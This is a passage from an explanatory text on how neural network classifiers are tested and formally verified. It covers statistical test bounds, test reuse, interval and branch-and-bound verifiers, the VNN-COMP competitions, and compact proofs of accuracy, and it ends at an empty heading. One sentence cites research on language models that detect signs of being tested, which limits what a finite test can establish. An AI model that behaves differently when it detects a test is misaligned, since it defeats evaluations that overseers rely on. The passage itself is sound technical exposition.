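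For a classifier, how serious this problem is depends largely on how engineers collect the inputs. If the weights are fixed, each label depends only on the current input, and the inputs are independent draws from D, then the results are independent. Real datasets often violate the last condition. If a test has 3,000 digits from 30 writers, and the network misreads every digit written by one writer in a thousand, the test effectively samples 30 writers and the network has a 97% chance of passing. Salako and Zhao mention that a run of successes can also mislead because the tests may be unusually easy or the method for checking answers may miss failures.

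### When the inputs in use are different

The bound applies to the distribution that supplied the test inputs. If no set of inputs is more than M times as probable in use as in the test, the error rate in use is at most M × e. Suppose children write 0.1% of the envelopes in a test and 5% of those in December. M is then about 50, so an error rate of 0.1% in the test could become 5% in December. In the nursery with four children under seven, the only inputs were ones that made up 0.014% of the uniform distribution, so M was almost 7,000.

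Engineers usually don't know M, because they can't foresee every change. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody had a general way to convert a result from one environment to another. Zhao and colleagues treat a self-driving car's move to another country as a change to a new, unknown failure rate. Past results then help only as far as the assessor can justify a relation between the old rate and the new one. Test engineers can also weight their samples towards the conditions they expect in use.

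Even a careful attempt to reproduce a distribution may fail. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that researchers built by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy was generally lower on the new images. The researchers found little or no sign that past use of the old test sets caused the drop, so small differences between the old and new images are a likely cause.

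### When engineers reuse the test

The bound also assumes that engineers chose the classifier without using the test set. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, points out that this stops being true once someone changes a model in response to its test score. In the extreme case, an engineer could store the right answer for every test image on which the network failed. The network would then pass the same test, but its error rate on new images would barely change.

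If engineers choose m candidates before the test, they can keep the chance of passing any bad classifier below 5% by allowing each one a chance of 0.05/m. The number of inputs needed grows slowly with m. For ε = 10⁻³, it is 7,598 for 100 candidates and 16,803 for a million. For the age-estimation software, the original bound still holds if a single cut-off is set after the test and the minors are sampled independently, although Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that setting it then could make the result optimistic. A cut-off just above the highest estimate in the test lets through a share ε or more of all minors only if none of the n minors tested came from the top share ε of estimates, which has probability (1 − ε)ⁿ.

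Choices that depend on earlier scores are harder to allow for. Suppose a test has 10,000 images, each with one of two labels, and an engineer submits 1,000 classifiers that label images at random. The engineer keeps each classifier that scores above 50%, reverses the labels of those that score below, and combines them by majority vote. The combined classifier scores about 60% on the test, though its accuracy on new images is 50%.

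*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) reports that collecting fresh data for each test was previously the only known safe approach, and offers a method for reusing one test set. Such methods add noise to the reported results, so engineers learn less about individual examples. In the worst case, these methods support quadratically more queries than an ordinary test set.

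Reusing test sets has caused less overfitting in practice than the worst case allows. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers had reported hundreds of results on one set of 50,000 images, with probably thousands more unreported trials, and that the best models still did well on newly collected images. Models that ranked higher on the old ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets also did better on the new ones. A new test set for MNIST showed no overfitting either. This evidence supports using old test sets to compare models, but it gives less support to a claim that an error rate is below 0.1%, because a few memorised answers can decide whether a classifier passes a zero-failure test.

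### When errors fall in a rare region

Even if every assumption holds, the bound covers only the total probability of error. A classifier that passes on 2,995 digits could still misread every 7 written in some unusual style, as long as such digits make up less than 0.1% of the mail. In an office that handles ten million digits a day, that could mean nearly 10,000 errors a day, all affecting the few people who write their 7s that way.

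To show that the error rate is also below 0.1% inside a region of probability 10⁻⁴, engineers would need 2,995 inputs from that region. To find that many by random sampling, they would have to draw about 30 million inputs. Collecting them directly takes much less work, but someone must first suspect that the region matters.

Ordinary software has many faults of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such faults hardly affect the average, but they can matter a great deal if someone chooses the inputs. A person who finds the unusual 7 can send it every day, and then D no longer describes the inputs.

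### Networks that agree on a test and differ elsewhere

Two networks can give the same label on a whole test set and still compute different functions. Suppose a second network is the same as the correct one described earlier for comparing two integers, except that it adds 100 × max(0, b − 62) to its score for "first". For integers from 0 to 63, the added term is zero unless b = 63. When b = 63, the second network returns "first", which is wrong because a is smaller. This happens on 63 of the 4,032 pairs. A test on 100 random pairs includes none of them about 21% of the time, and the two networks then have identical results.

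If the constant 62 becomes 63, the extra unit is off on every pair in the support, so no test on the support can distinguish the two networks. The same was true of the subtraction program and the lookup table.

A task is underspecified when its training data fit many different solutions. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat this as a general problem for the field. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) presents a method that detects underspecification by training several models to perform about equally well on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data. The more such models training can produce, the more underspecified the task is. The paper concludes that all but the simplest tasks are underspecified to some extent, and warns that good results on one kind of unfamiliar data may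 be accidental and don't guarantee reliability. In a related result, Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, finds that if a language model can pick up signs of being tested, a finite test can only narrow it down to a group of models that behave alike under that test.

This is why Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want engineers to study the algorithms that networks learn as well as their test results. They also describe how learning could favour an unintended solution. In a theory of Bayesian learning, a simple solution with a slightly higher loss is preferred to a complex, more accurate one while

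n / ln n < (difference in complexity) / (difference in loss),

where n is now the number of training examples. If the simple solution has a complexity lower by 5 and a loss higher by 0.001, it is preferred up to about 54,500 examples. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian inference, but they cite an experiment with small transformers in which training followed a similar course, first approaching the simpler solution and later moving to the more complex one.

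They also consider the objection that testing has been enough so far and may continue to be. They reply that theory becomes necessary when engineers push a technology beyond its normal conditions, as happened with high-pressure steam engines. How much this argument matters for a classifier depends on where engineers use it. If two networks each have an error rate of at most ε under D, they disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of inputs from D, however different their algorithms are. A fresh random test can therefore support using either network on inputs from D. Under another distribution, they could disagree on every input, and a test on D gives no reason to prefer either one.

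## Proving one label over a whole region of inputs

A random test rarely finds errors in a small region, because few of its inputs fall there. A verifier can examine such a region directly. This program uses the network's weights to try to prove that a stated property holds for every input in the region. If it proves that the network gives them all the same label, the region is certified.

The usual region is a box around a single input. An engineer chooses a radius r and lets each number in the input change by up to r. If the label stays the same everywhere in the box, the network is locally robust at that input. For images, r is the largest change allowed to any one pixel, with brightness measured from 0 to 1.

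### Interval propagation

Interval propagation works through the network layer by layer and calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could take in the box. Suppose a network takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Its score for label A is max(0, x₁ − x₂), and its score for label B is max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). An engineer wants to prove that the network returns A throughout the box of radius 0.1 around (0.5, 0.2), where x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3.

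The difference x₁ − x₂ is smallest at 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and largest at 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the score for A lies in [0.1, 0.5]. The sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies in [−0.5, −0.1], so the score for B is always 0. The margin, the score for A minus the score for B, therefore lies in [0.1, 0.5]. Since it is always positive, the network returns A for all of the infinitely many inputs in the box. For a network with ten labels, the proof needs nine such margins, one for each competing label.

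The method takes only about twice as much arithmetic as running the network once. It is sound, since the true range always lies inside the calculated one. But it is incomplete, because the calculated range can be so wide that the proof fails even though the property holds.

For example, if x₁ runs from 0.4 to 0.6, the margin max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₁ − 0.1) is always exactly 0.1. Interval propagation bounds the first term by [0.4, 0.6] and the second by [0.3, 0.5], which gives [−0.1, 0.3] for the margin. To reach −0.1, x₁ would have to be 0.4 in the first term and 0.6 in the second. The bounds are loose because the method treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on the same x₁. In a deep network this error can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are useless.

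### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation tracks this dependence by bounding each unit with linear functions of the inputs. In the last example, both units are on throughout the box, so their outputs are exactly x₁ and x₁ − 0.1, and their difference is 0.1.

Units that can be either on or off within the region are harder to bound. If a unit's sum z can be anything from a negative number l to a positive number u, the verifier encloses the bent graph of max(0, z) between two straight lines:

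s × z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l),

where the slope s can be any number from 0 to 1.

Suppose the margin is max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.1) + 0.05, with x from −1 to 1. It is never below 0.05, but interval propagation gives a lower bound of −0.85. Under linear relaxation, the first term is at least s × x for any slope s from 0 to 1, and the second is at most 0.45(x + 1), so the margin is at least (s − 0.45)x − 0.4. The lowest value of this bound is −0.85 when s = 0 and improves to −0.4 at the best slope, s = 0.45, which is still too low to prove that the margin is positive.

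Branch-and-bound completes the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is negative, both units are off and the margin is exactly 0.05. If x is from 0 to 1, the first unit's output is x. The second unit's sum now ranges only from −0.1 to 0.9, so its output is at most 0.9x and the margin is at least 0.1x + 0.05. The margin is positive in both cases, so the property holds.

On a larger network, the verifier splits on one unit after another, drops each case it proves, and keeps splitting the rest. This method is complete for ReLU networks because at worst it checks every linear piece. However, the number of cases can double with every split.

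### What verifiers can handle

Developers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, which had 13 tools and 3,618 problems on 553 networks. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, which averaged about two and a half minutes. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and there is no penalty for running out of time. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with linear relaxation and uses an optimiser to choose the relaxation's slopes.

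The aircraft collision avoidance networks show how much faster verification has become. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) note in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original proofs took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems on these networks.

The networks in the 2026 competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, but parameter count alone is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Some networks with more than 60 million parameters have only two or five inputs. The largest network classifies photographs and has 150,528 inputs, but some of its 18 problems allow only a single pixel to change. A network's inclusion in the competition also doesn't show that any verifier can prove much about it.

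Other image problems use networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort small photographs into 100 or 200 classes. The competition also includes two image transformers, each with fewer than 80,000 parameters and about 60% accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the designers of the transformer problems kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are difficult to verify, and let each pixel change by only 1/255. The designers also left out images that a basic method could already verify and most images with easily found counterexamples. A tool's success rate on these problems therefore doesn't measure its success rate on ordinary images.

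Verifiers can have bugs, so the competition includes problems with known answers. One set converts 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks, much as in the proof of NP-completeness. In another set, every problem has a counterexample that standard searches are unlikely to find, so a tool that reports a proof probably has a bug. These checks matter more as verifiers become quicker to write. For example, vibecheck, which came second in 2026, took its developers two months to build with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

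Some entries also give answers weaker than proofs. SobolBox samples a network and searches for extreme outputs, and if it finds no violation, it can report that the property holds. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound. NNV, another tool, has a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Rounding is also a problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round every result. To check a counterexample, the 2026 organisers ran the network in a fixed software environment. They required the input to lie exactly within the stated region, because the tolerance in earlier rounds could make a false counterexample count as valid. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but the organisers didn't treat the result as disproving another tool's proof. Ladner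 and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome for inputs extremely close to a boundary can still depend on how the arithmetic is done. A proof about the exact network may therefore not apply to the running program at inputs where two scores are nearly equal.

### The covering argument

A certified region establishes only that the network is consistent there. To conclude that its labels match the experts' answers on the whole support S, engineers need a set of regions R₁, …, R_k that meets four conditions:

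1. Every input in S lies in at least one region.
2. A verifier has proved that the network gives one label, yᵢ, throughout each Rᵢ.
3. Each Rᵢ contains an input from S that experts have labelled, and their answer is yᵢ.
4. The expert answer h is the same for all inputs in S that lie in the same region.

These conditions imply exact agreement. Any input x in S lies in some region Rᵢ by the first condition, so f(x) = yᵢ by the second. The third condition guarantees that the experts gave the answer yᵢ for some input in Rᵢ, and the fourth guarantees that they would give the same answer for x, so h(x) = yᵢ = f(x). If the regions miss inputs with a total probability of at most ε, the same argument gives ε-agreement.

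In the four-integer task, 256 regions cover every possible input, one for each combination of the largest number's position (four options) and its value m (64 options). Within a region, each of the other three numbers can be anything from 0 to m. For example, the region with 50 in the first position contains 51³ = 132,651 inputs, and the right answer for all of them is 50. The formula for h guarantees the first and fourth conditions and supplies the answers for the third, so all that remains is to prove that the network returns m throughout each region. If the network gives any wrong answers, some of those proofs will fail.

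For digits, every condition is difficult to meet.

### Why boxes around images leave gaps

Geng and colleagues show that certified boxes fall far short of covering the digit images. One test image of a 1 is 0.53 from the nearest training image, measured by the largest change to any pixel. But an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 from the original, is labeled 8 by the network. A certified box around the training image must therefore have a radius below 0.2, much too small to reach the test image.

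The gap is typical. For every digit, even the two most similar images are much farther apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition. Geng and colleagues report that such boxes around the training images cover 0% of the test images. The distances are large because a single pixel can determine them. If a thin stroke moves sideways by one pixel, some dark pixels become light and the distance can be close to 1, although a reader sees the same digit.

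Larger boxes can't solve the problem. At a radius of 0.5, every box contains the all-mid-grey image, because every brightness between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of mid-grey. The network gives that image only one label, so at most one of the ten digits can have certified boxes of that size. More training images would help, but filling the whole input space with boxes of radius 0.05 would take 10⁷⁸⁴ of them. Covering only the support would take far fewer, but nobody knows how many.

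The fourth condition, that the expert answer is constant in each region, is also easier to meet with small boxes. If each pixel changes by at most 1/255, no reader will notice the difference. But a box of radius 0.2 can contain versions of an image with and without a faint pen stroke. In the earlier example with five readers, a stroke like this changed the panel's answer to 2, so a box that includes both versions can contain images with different correct answers. Handwriting also varies gradually between clear 4s and clear 9s. Boxes must be very small near the point where the expert answer changes, so engineers would probably have to leave unclear images out of the claim.

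The third condition requires a correct expert label in every region, so the labelling work grows with the number of regions. If a recorded label is wrong and the network has learned the same mistake, the covering argument will appear to certify that mistake for a whole region. A verifier could instead certify a new box around each input as it arrives. Every new input would then lie in a certified region, but an expert would usually not have labelled any input in that region, so the network's label could still be wrong.

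### Regions defined by activation patterns

Two images can differ greatly in their pixels and still turn many of the same units on and off. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) uses this to define regions by activation patterns. Each pattern specifies whether certain units are on or off and leaves the others free, and its region contains every input that matches the pattern.

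A small network with two inputs and two hidden layers shows how one label can be proved over a whole region. The first layer computes a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂). Consider the activation pattern in which the first unit is on and the second is off. The inputs that produce it are those with x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which form an unbounded wedge. The second layer computes max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b). In the wedge, a = x₁ − x₂ and b = 0, so these outputs are 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and 0. The score for class 1 is the first output minus the second, and the score for class 2 is the reverse, so class 1 has the larger score throughout the wedge.

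Fixing a unit's state simplifies the proof because the verifier no longer has to check both states. If a pattern also fixes all the earlier units that feed into the units it fixes, a list of linear inequalities describes its region, but such regions often contain very few inputs. Patterns that fix units only in a later layer can cover many more inputs, because many combinations of earlier states can lead to the same later ones.

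Gopinath and colleagues find patterns in two ways. The first method records the state of every unit for one input. An algorithm then drops units from this pattern, beginning with the last layer, and uses a verifier to check each time whether the pattern still guarantees the label. It stops when it can't drop any more units without losing the proof. The second method records the states of one layer for many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the label from them. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern, and a verifier checks whether it guarantees the label.

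Patterns can also break a hard proof into easier steps. For one property of an aircraft collision avoidance network, Gopinath and colleagues proved that all inputs in a given region follow a pattern in the fifth layer, and that this pattern guarantees the required advice. The two proofs took 7 minutes, while a direct proof took 31. But the second proof succeeded only after the researchers fixed 48 of the layer's 50 units. For another property, a direct attempt did not succeed in 12 hours. The researchers proved it by dividing the region into parts and running the proofs in parallel. The longest took 2 hours 10 minutes.

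*Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) fixes units to enlarge a region around a known input. The method first uses a general-purpose logic solver to prove that this input can't receive another label. A technique called Craig interpolation then extracts from the proof a weaker condition that still rules out every other label. All inputs that meet this condition therefore have the same label, and the region they form need not be a box.

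Kolárik and colleagues fix some hidden units in the states they have for the starting input. Each fixed unit can exclude inputs from the region. For other units, the solver tries the preferred state first, which speeds up the search without excluding the opposite state. In a separate trial that treated the network as a sequence of steps, proofs that had run out of time could be finished when units were fixed.

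### What a pattern for "1" covers

Geng and colleagues make one pattern for each digit from the training images. For the digit 1, they count how often each unit is on across the training images of 1s. The pattern requires a unit to be on if it is on for at least a chosen share of those images, and off if it is off for at least that share. All other units are free. Lowering the share fixes more units, so fewer images follow the pattern. The counts below are for the 10,000 MNIST test images, of which 1,135 have the label 1.

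| Share of training 1s on which a unit's state must agree | Test images of 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,124 | 8 |
| 99% | 959 | 0 |
| 95% | 456 | 0 |
| 90% | 126 | 0 |

A verifier proved that the network returns 1 for every input that follows the 99% pattern, however far that input is from the training images. This one region covers 84% of the test images of 1s, whereas boxes around the training images cover none. The 100% pattern covers even more, but the verifier found inputs that follow it for which the network does not return 1, including within 0.2 of the training image described earlier.

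Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with boxes, using seven digit images from the 2021 competition whose boxes were known to contain counterexamples. When they considered only inputs in the box that also followed the 99% pattern, they could prove one label for six of the seven images at a radius of 0.3, and for all seven at 0.05. This didn't make the network more robust. The counterexamples were still in the boxes, but the proofs didn't cover them because they didn't follow the pattern.

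These proofs concern only the network's labels, and checking whether experts would agree with them requires labelled images. The 959 test images are good evidence for the 99% pattern. If they were a random sample of the inputs in use that follow this pattern, the zero-failure formula would rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate of 0.31% or more among such inputs.

Geng and colleagues say the test image mentioned earlier, whose recorded label is 7, follows the verified pattern for 1. This conflicts with their count of zero in the table, unless the image follows only the 100% pattern. If it does follow the verified pattern, the network must label it 1, but the proof doesn't show whether the network or the recorded label is wrong.

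Across all ten 99% patterns, 7,815 test images follow the pattern for their recorded digit and 24 follow the pattern for a different one. Geng and colleagues proved that no input can follow the 99% patterns for two digits at once, so these are 24 separate images. They attribute such conflicts to problems in the data and show examples that also look ambiguous to people. This explanation may be right, but only experts could confirm it.

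A more basic difficulty is that the patterns come from the network under test, whereas an engineer can define a box without knowing anything about the network. If a network processes 7s without a clear top stroke in the same way as 1s, those 7s will match its pattern for 1, and the verifier will prove that they all receive the label 1. The problem is greatest for units close to the output, whose states may indicate little more than the label. Gopinath and colleagues warn that patterns too close to the output are uninteresting because they may group together all the inputs with the same label.

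### Using a second network in the specification

A proof can also cover larger changes if a second network produces the images. One problem in the competition joins an image generator to an MNIST classifier. The generator takes a digit image and a short list of numbers, and uses the numbers to slant the digit by different amounts. The verifier tries to prove that the classifier correctly labels every image the generator can produce from a small range of those numbers. Slanting a digit can move its strokes by several pixels, so these images can lie far outside any useful box around the original.

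The proof covers only the images that the generator produces. If the generator never produces the slants that occur in real handwriting, the region won't include them. If it sometimes turns a 7 into an image that readers see as a 1, the expert answer isn't constant over the region. The competition problem therefore depends on how well the generator represents changes in handwriting, which people have to check by looking at samples.

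A second network can also recognise a concept in an image. In another competition problem, one network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance for all inputs within small ranges. No formula for pixel values defines "a vehicle 20 metres ahead", so the second network substitutes for one. A successful proof shows only that the estimated and requested distances are close, and both can be wrong for the image if, for example, both networks treat a shadow as the edge of the vehicle.

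The safeNLP problems, which Kaulen and colleagues describe, come from two sets of sentences, one about medical advice and the other about whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The designers made variations of each sentence that were meant to keep its meaning, used a network to turn them into lists of numbers, and found the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier tries to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. A proof would not check whether every variation really keeps its meaning, or whether any sentence with a different meaning also falls in the box, and the fourth condition depends on both.

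Until recently, engineers had to join such networks into one before using most verifiers, because the competition's specification language could describe properties of only a single network. According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 version of that language, VNN-LIB 2.0, can refer to several networks in one specification. This makes such properties easier to write but doesn't improve the accuracy of the second network's judgements.

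### Requirements in plain language

People usually express requirements in words, such as "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". The beak appears in a different place in each photograph, so no fixed list of pixels can express this. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, built a system that translates such sentences into standard queries for existing verifiers. It works in four steps:

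1. A language model extracts the object, "bird beak", and the operation, "occlude".
2. A second model finds the object in a particular photograph and draws a box around it.
3. The user approves or rejects the box.
4. A program writes a query in which only the pixels inside the box can change, and sends it to the verifier.

The system was tested on photographs of birds and a table of credit applications. Depending on the language model and its settings, it identified the object correctly in 85% to 98% of requests and the operation in 95% to 100%. Finding the right column in the credit table was then simple, and the system succeeded every time. Finding the right part of a bird photograph was much harder, and the best single configuration succeeded 55% of the time. At least one configuration was right in 83% of cases, but in practice someone would have to pick out the correct box.

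The approval step is essential because, if the box surrounds a wing instead of the beak, the verifier can give a sound proof about the wrong pixels. Small differences in wording matter too. Elboher and colleagues suggest translating a requirement about applicants "younger than 50" into the condition that age is at most 50, which also includes people who are exactly 50. This mistake only makes the requirement stricter, but a mistake in the other direction would leave out people it was meant to protect.

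Even a correct translation can lose part of the requirement. The sentence about the bird requires the correct label, but the resulting query only requires the network to keep the label it gave the original photograph. If the network labels a crow as a raven and keeps that label however the beak's pixels change, the verifier will report that the property holds. Someone still has to check the original label against an expert's answer.

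## Proving accuracy from an account of how the network works

A region verifier does not use any information about what a network has learned. Someone who has worked out the network's algorithm can sometimes prove more, with less computation, about all inputs at once. Researchers call recovering such algorithms from the weights mechanistic interpretability, and they call the resulting description a mechanistic account. Gross and colleagues used a mechanistic account to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They call the result a compact proof, because it can be far shorter than a record of running the network on every input.

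### A program that returns a lower bound

The theorem has the form

E[s(h(x), f(x))] ≥ b,

where x is a random input from D and s scores the network's answer against the correct one. Gross and colleagues give 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the left side is the accuracy and the theorem is ε-agreement with ε = 1 − b.

A program C takes the network's weights and returns a number. A mathematical argument Q shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true accuracy. Running C on a particular network gives b, and the proof consists of Q and a record of that run. Q is short compared with the record, so Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

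Because Q holds for any weights, a mistake in the mechanistic account can't make the bound false. The account only guides the choice of program. If a network doesn't work as the account describes, C returns a lower number, perhaps 0.

At one extreme, a program can return 0 for every network, which is always a valid lower bound on accuracy and takes no work. At the other, it can run the network on every input and return the exact accuracy. A program between these extremes examines fewer cases and lets each case stand for many inputs. It has to assume the worst about every detail it skips, since a skipped detail might turn a right answer into a wrong one. Shorter proofs skip more, so their bounds are usually lower. A good account of how the network works identifies details that hardly affect the answer, so that assuming the worst about them lowers the bound only slightly.

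### The algorithm in the four-integer network

The four-integer network has only 8,320 weights. For each integer in the input, it looks up one list of 32 numbers for the integer and another for its position, and adds the two lists. It then calculates an attention score from the last position to each of the four positions, and softmax turns these scores into attention weights. Each integer contributes to each of the 64 output scores. The network averages these contributions using the attention weights, then adds a direct contribution from the last integer.

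Multiplying the weight matrices together reduces all of this to five tables:

| Table | Contents | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Attention by number | The attention score each last integer gives to each integer | 64 × 64 |
| Attention by position | The part of the attention score that depends on position | 64 × 4 |
| Copying | What attending to each integer adds to each output score | 64 × 64 |
| Output by position | What attending to each position adds to each output score | 4 × 64 |
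| Direct path | What the last integer adds to each output score by itself | 64 × 64 |

Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and then compared their account with summary figures for all 151 networks. The network attends mostly to the largest number and copies it to the output. On average, the attention score rises by 1.236 when the number increases by 1, whatever the last integer is. After softmax, each number therefore gets about exp(1.236) = 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the copying table, the entry that links a number to itself is on average 21.7 higher than the other entries in its row.

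For the input (10, 49, 50, 20), these averages give 50 about 77% of the attention and 49 about 23%. The score for "50" then exceeds the score for "49" by roughly (0.77 − 0.23) × 21.7, or 12. For (49, 49, 49, 50), the three 49s together get 47% of the attention, and the difference shrinks to about 1.5. The network is therefore most at risk of error when several numbers are just below the largest. Entries in the direct path have an average size of 2.5, so they could matter in such a case, though they make little difference overall.

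The effects of position are small too. When Gross and colleagues set the position part of the attention scores to zero, the average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993. Copying is less reliable for numbers below about 7, whose own entries are not always the largest in their rows of the copying table. This matters most when all four numbers are that small, but those 2,401 inputs are too few to account for most of the networks' errors.

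### The brute-force proof and the cubic proof

The brute-force proof runs the whole network on every input, so it needs no account of how the network works. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 140 trillion.

The cubic proof is named for the amount of computation it needs, which grows with the cube of the number of possible integers. It examines only pure sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other number, possibly repeated. For example, the input (48, 49, 50, 50) isn't pure because it contains both 48 and 49 besides 50, which is both the largest and the last number. The proof replaces it with the pure sequences (48, 48, 50, 50) and (49, 49, 50, 50).

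A simplified calculation shows why this is enough. Suppose attention trebles with each step, so that 48, 49 and 50 get attention in the proportions 1, 3 and 9. Attending only to 48, 49 or 50 would put the wrong answer "49" ahead of "50" by 0, 20 or −20. The network averages these figures:

| Input | Calculation | Lead of "49" over "50" |
|---|---|---|
| (48, 48, 50, 50) | (0 + 0 − 180 − 180) / (1 + 1 + 9 + 9) | −18.0 |
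| (48, 49, 50, 50) | (0 + 60 − 180 − 180) / (1 + 3 + 9 + 9) | −13.6 |
| (49, 49, 50, 50) | (60 + 60 − 180 − 180) / (3 + 3 + 9 + 9) | −10.0 |

The numerator for the mixed input is halfway between the numerators for the two pure ones, and so is the denominator. The result is therefore a weighted average of the two pure results and lies between them. If "49" loses on both pure sequences, it also loses on the mixed one. The same holds for every other wrong answer. Gross and colleagues prove a general version that allows for the effects of position.

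The program therefore goes through every combination of a largest number, a last number, another number and how often that other number occurs. There are 178,816 combinations for four integers. Each takes little computation because the program calculates the five tables once and then looks up their entries.

One combination can cover many inputs. For example, suppose the largest number is 50, the last number is 20, and two of the first three numbers are below 50. The program tries each number from 0 to 49 as the repeated one. If all 50 attempts succeed, the network is right on all 3 × 50² = 7,500 inputs of this kind. If only 45 succeed, the program counts 3 × 45² = 6,075 inputs as right and the other 1,425 as wrong, although the network may well get many of those right.

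The cubic proof checks only two arrangements of the first three numbers, the ones that give the other number the most and the least attention, rather than every order. It assumes position adds as much as it could to a wrong answer. In most cases it also combines the largest boost that the direct path gives any wrong answer with the largest that attention gives any wrong answer, even if these are different answers. The average bound is 0.9531, so the proof leaves about 770,000 correctly labelled inputs per network uncertified. But it takes only about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force.

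### A sub-cubic proof

A shorter proof can't consider the largest number, the last number and the other number together, because there are 64³ = 262,144 ways to choose three numbers. Considering two at a time takes far fewer steps, since there are 64² = 4,096 pairs.

The sub-cubic proof relies on the finding that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. It sets a gap g and treats all numbers at least g below the largest as a single group. For that group, the program assumes the most harmful attention and the most harmful copying behaviour, even if no single number has both. It counts an input as wrong if any other number in it is less than g below the largest, unless the two are equal. If the program used the same gap throughout, a gap of 2 would limit the bound to 93.9% and a gap of 6 would limit it to 72.2%, however good the network was. A smaller gap excludes fewer inputs but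 makes it harder to prove the network correct under the worst-case assumptions about the group.

The program treats the direct path in a similar way. For each wrong answer, it finds the last number that would boost that answer most and assumes this boost for every input. The result no longer depends on the actual last number, so the program doesn't have to go through the last numbers again for each possible largest number.

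Adding the worst cases of separate terms can give a very loose bound, because they may require different values of the same variable. Suppose a score is f(x, y) + g(y, z). When y = 1, f is 10 and g is −1 or 1, depending on z. When y = 2, f is 0 and g is 9 or 11. The score is never below 9. But the minimum of f is 0, at y = 2, and the minimum of g is −1, at y = 1, so adding them gives a lower bound of −1.

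Gross and colleagues avoid much of this loss with the "mean+diff trick", which moves the average of g over z into the first term. The first term then becomes 10 for both values of y, and what remains of g is −1 or 1, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9, the exact minimum. The program still considers only two variables at a time. The trick raises the sub-cubic proof's average bound from 0.349 to 0.702.

### Results over 151 networks

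Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 networks. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the bound across the networks for some of these strategies. A simplified table replaces each entry with a number for its row multiplied by a number for its column, plus an error that the program must bound.

| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 ± 0.0015 |
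| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 ± 0.0087 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 ± 0.033 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table | 2²² | 0.675 ± 0.035 |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 2²² | 0.284 ± 0.072 |
| Sub-cubic, simplified direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 ± 0.062 |
| The same, with a cruder error bound | 2²¹ | 0.0000034 |

The last bound guarantees only about 57 right answers out of 16,777,216. Always answering "63" would do far better, so this bound is vacuous. The better error bounds use the fact that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which score is highest. So only the differences within a row of a table matter, and the program can bound them without multiplying out the matrices.

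Simplifying the tables didn't save any operations at this size. The program still has to multiply out the copying table, because Gross and colleagues found no way to bound it with fewer operations. They link this to the account's incomplete explanation of how the network's weights copy numbers.

For this network, a sampled test gives a higher figure for less work. A zero-failure test for 99% accuracy needs 299 inputs, and a network with the average accuracy would pass it about 79% of the time. The cubic proof gives a lower figure, but an unlucky sample can't make it wrong. The proof also divides the inputs into groups and bounds the accuracy on each. Someone who knows how often each group occurs in use can weight the groups to get a bound for that distribution without running the program again. For the nursery with four children under seven, the bound might be low, since copying is unreliable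 for such small numbers.

The advantage over brute force grows with longer inputs. Gross and colleagues trained further networks on longer sequences and applied the same strategies. The cubic proof gave average bounds of 94.1% for five integers, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, each in under two minutes. For twenty integers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, a large language model from 2020.

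### Proofs as a measure of understanding

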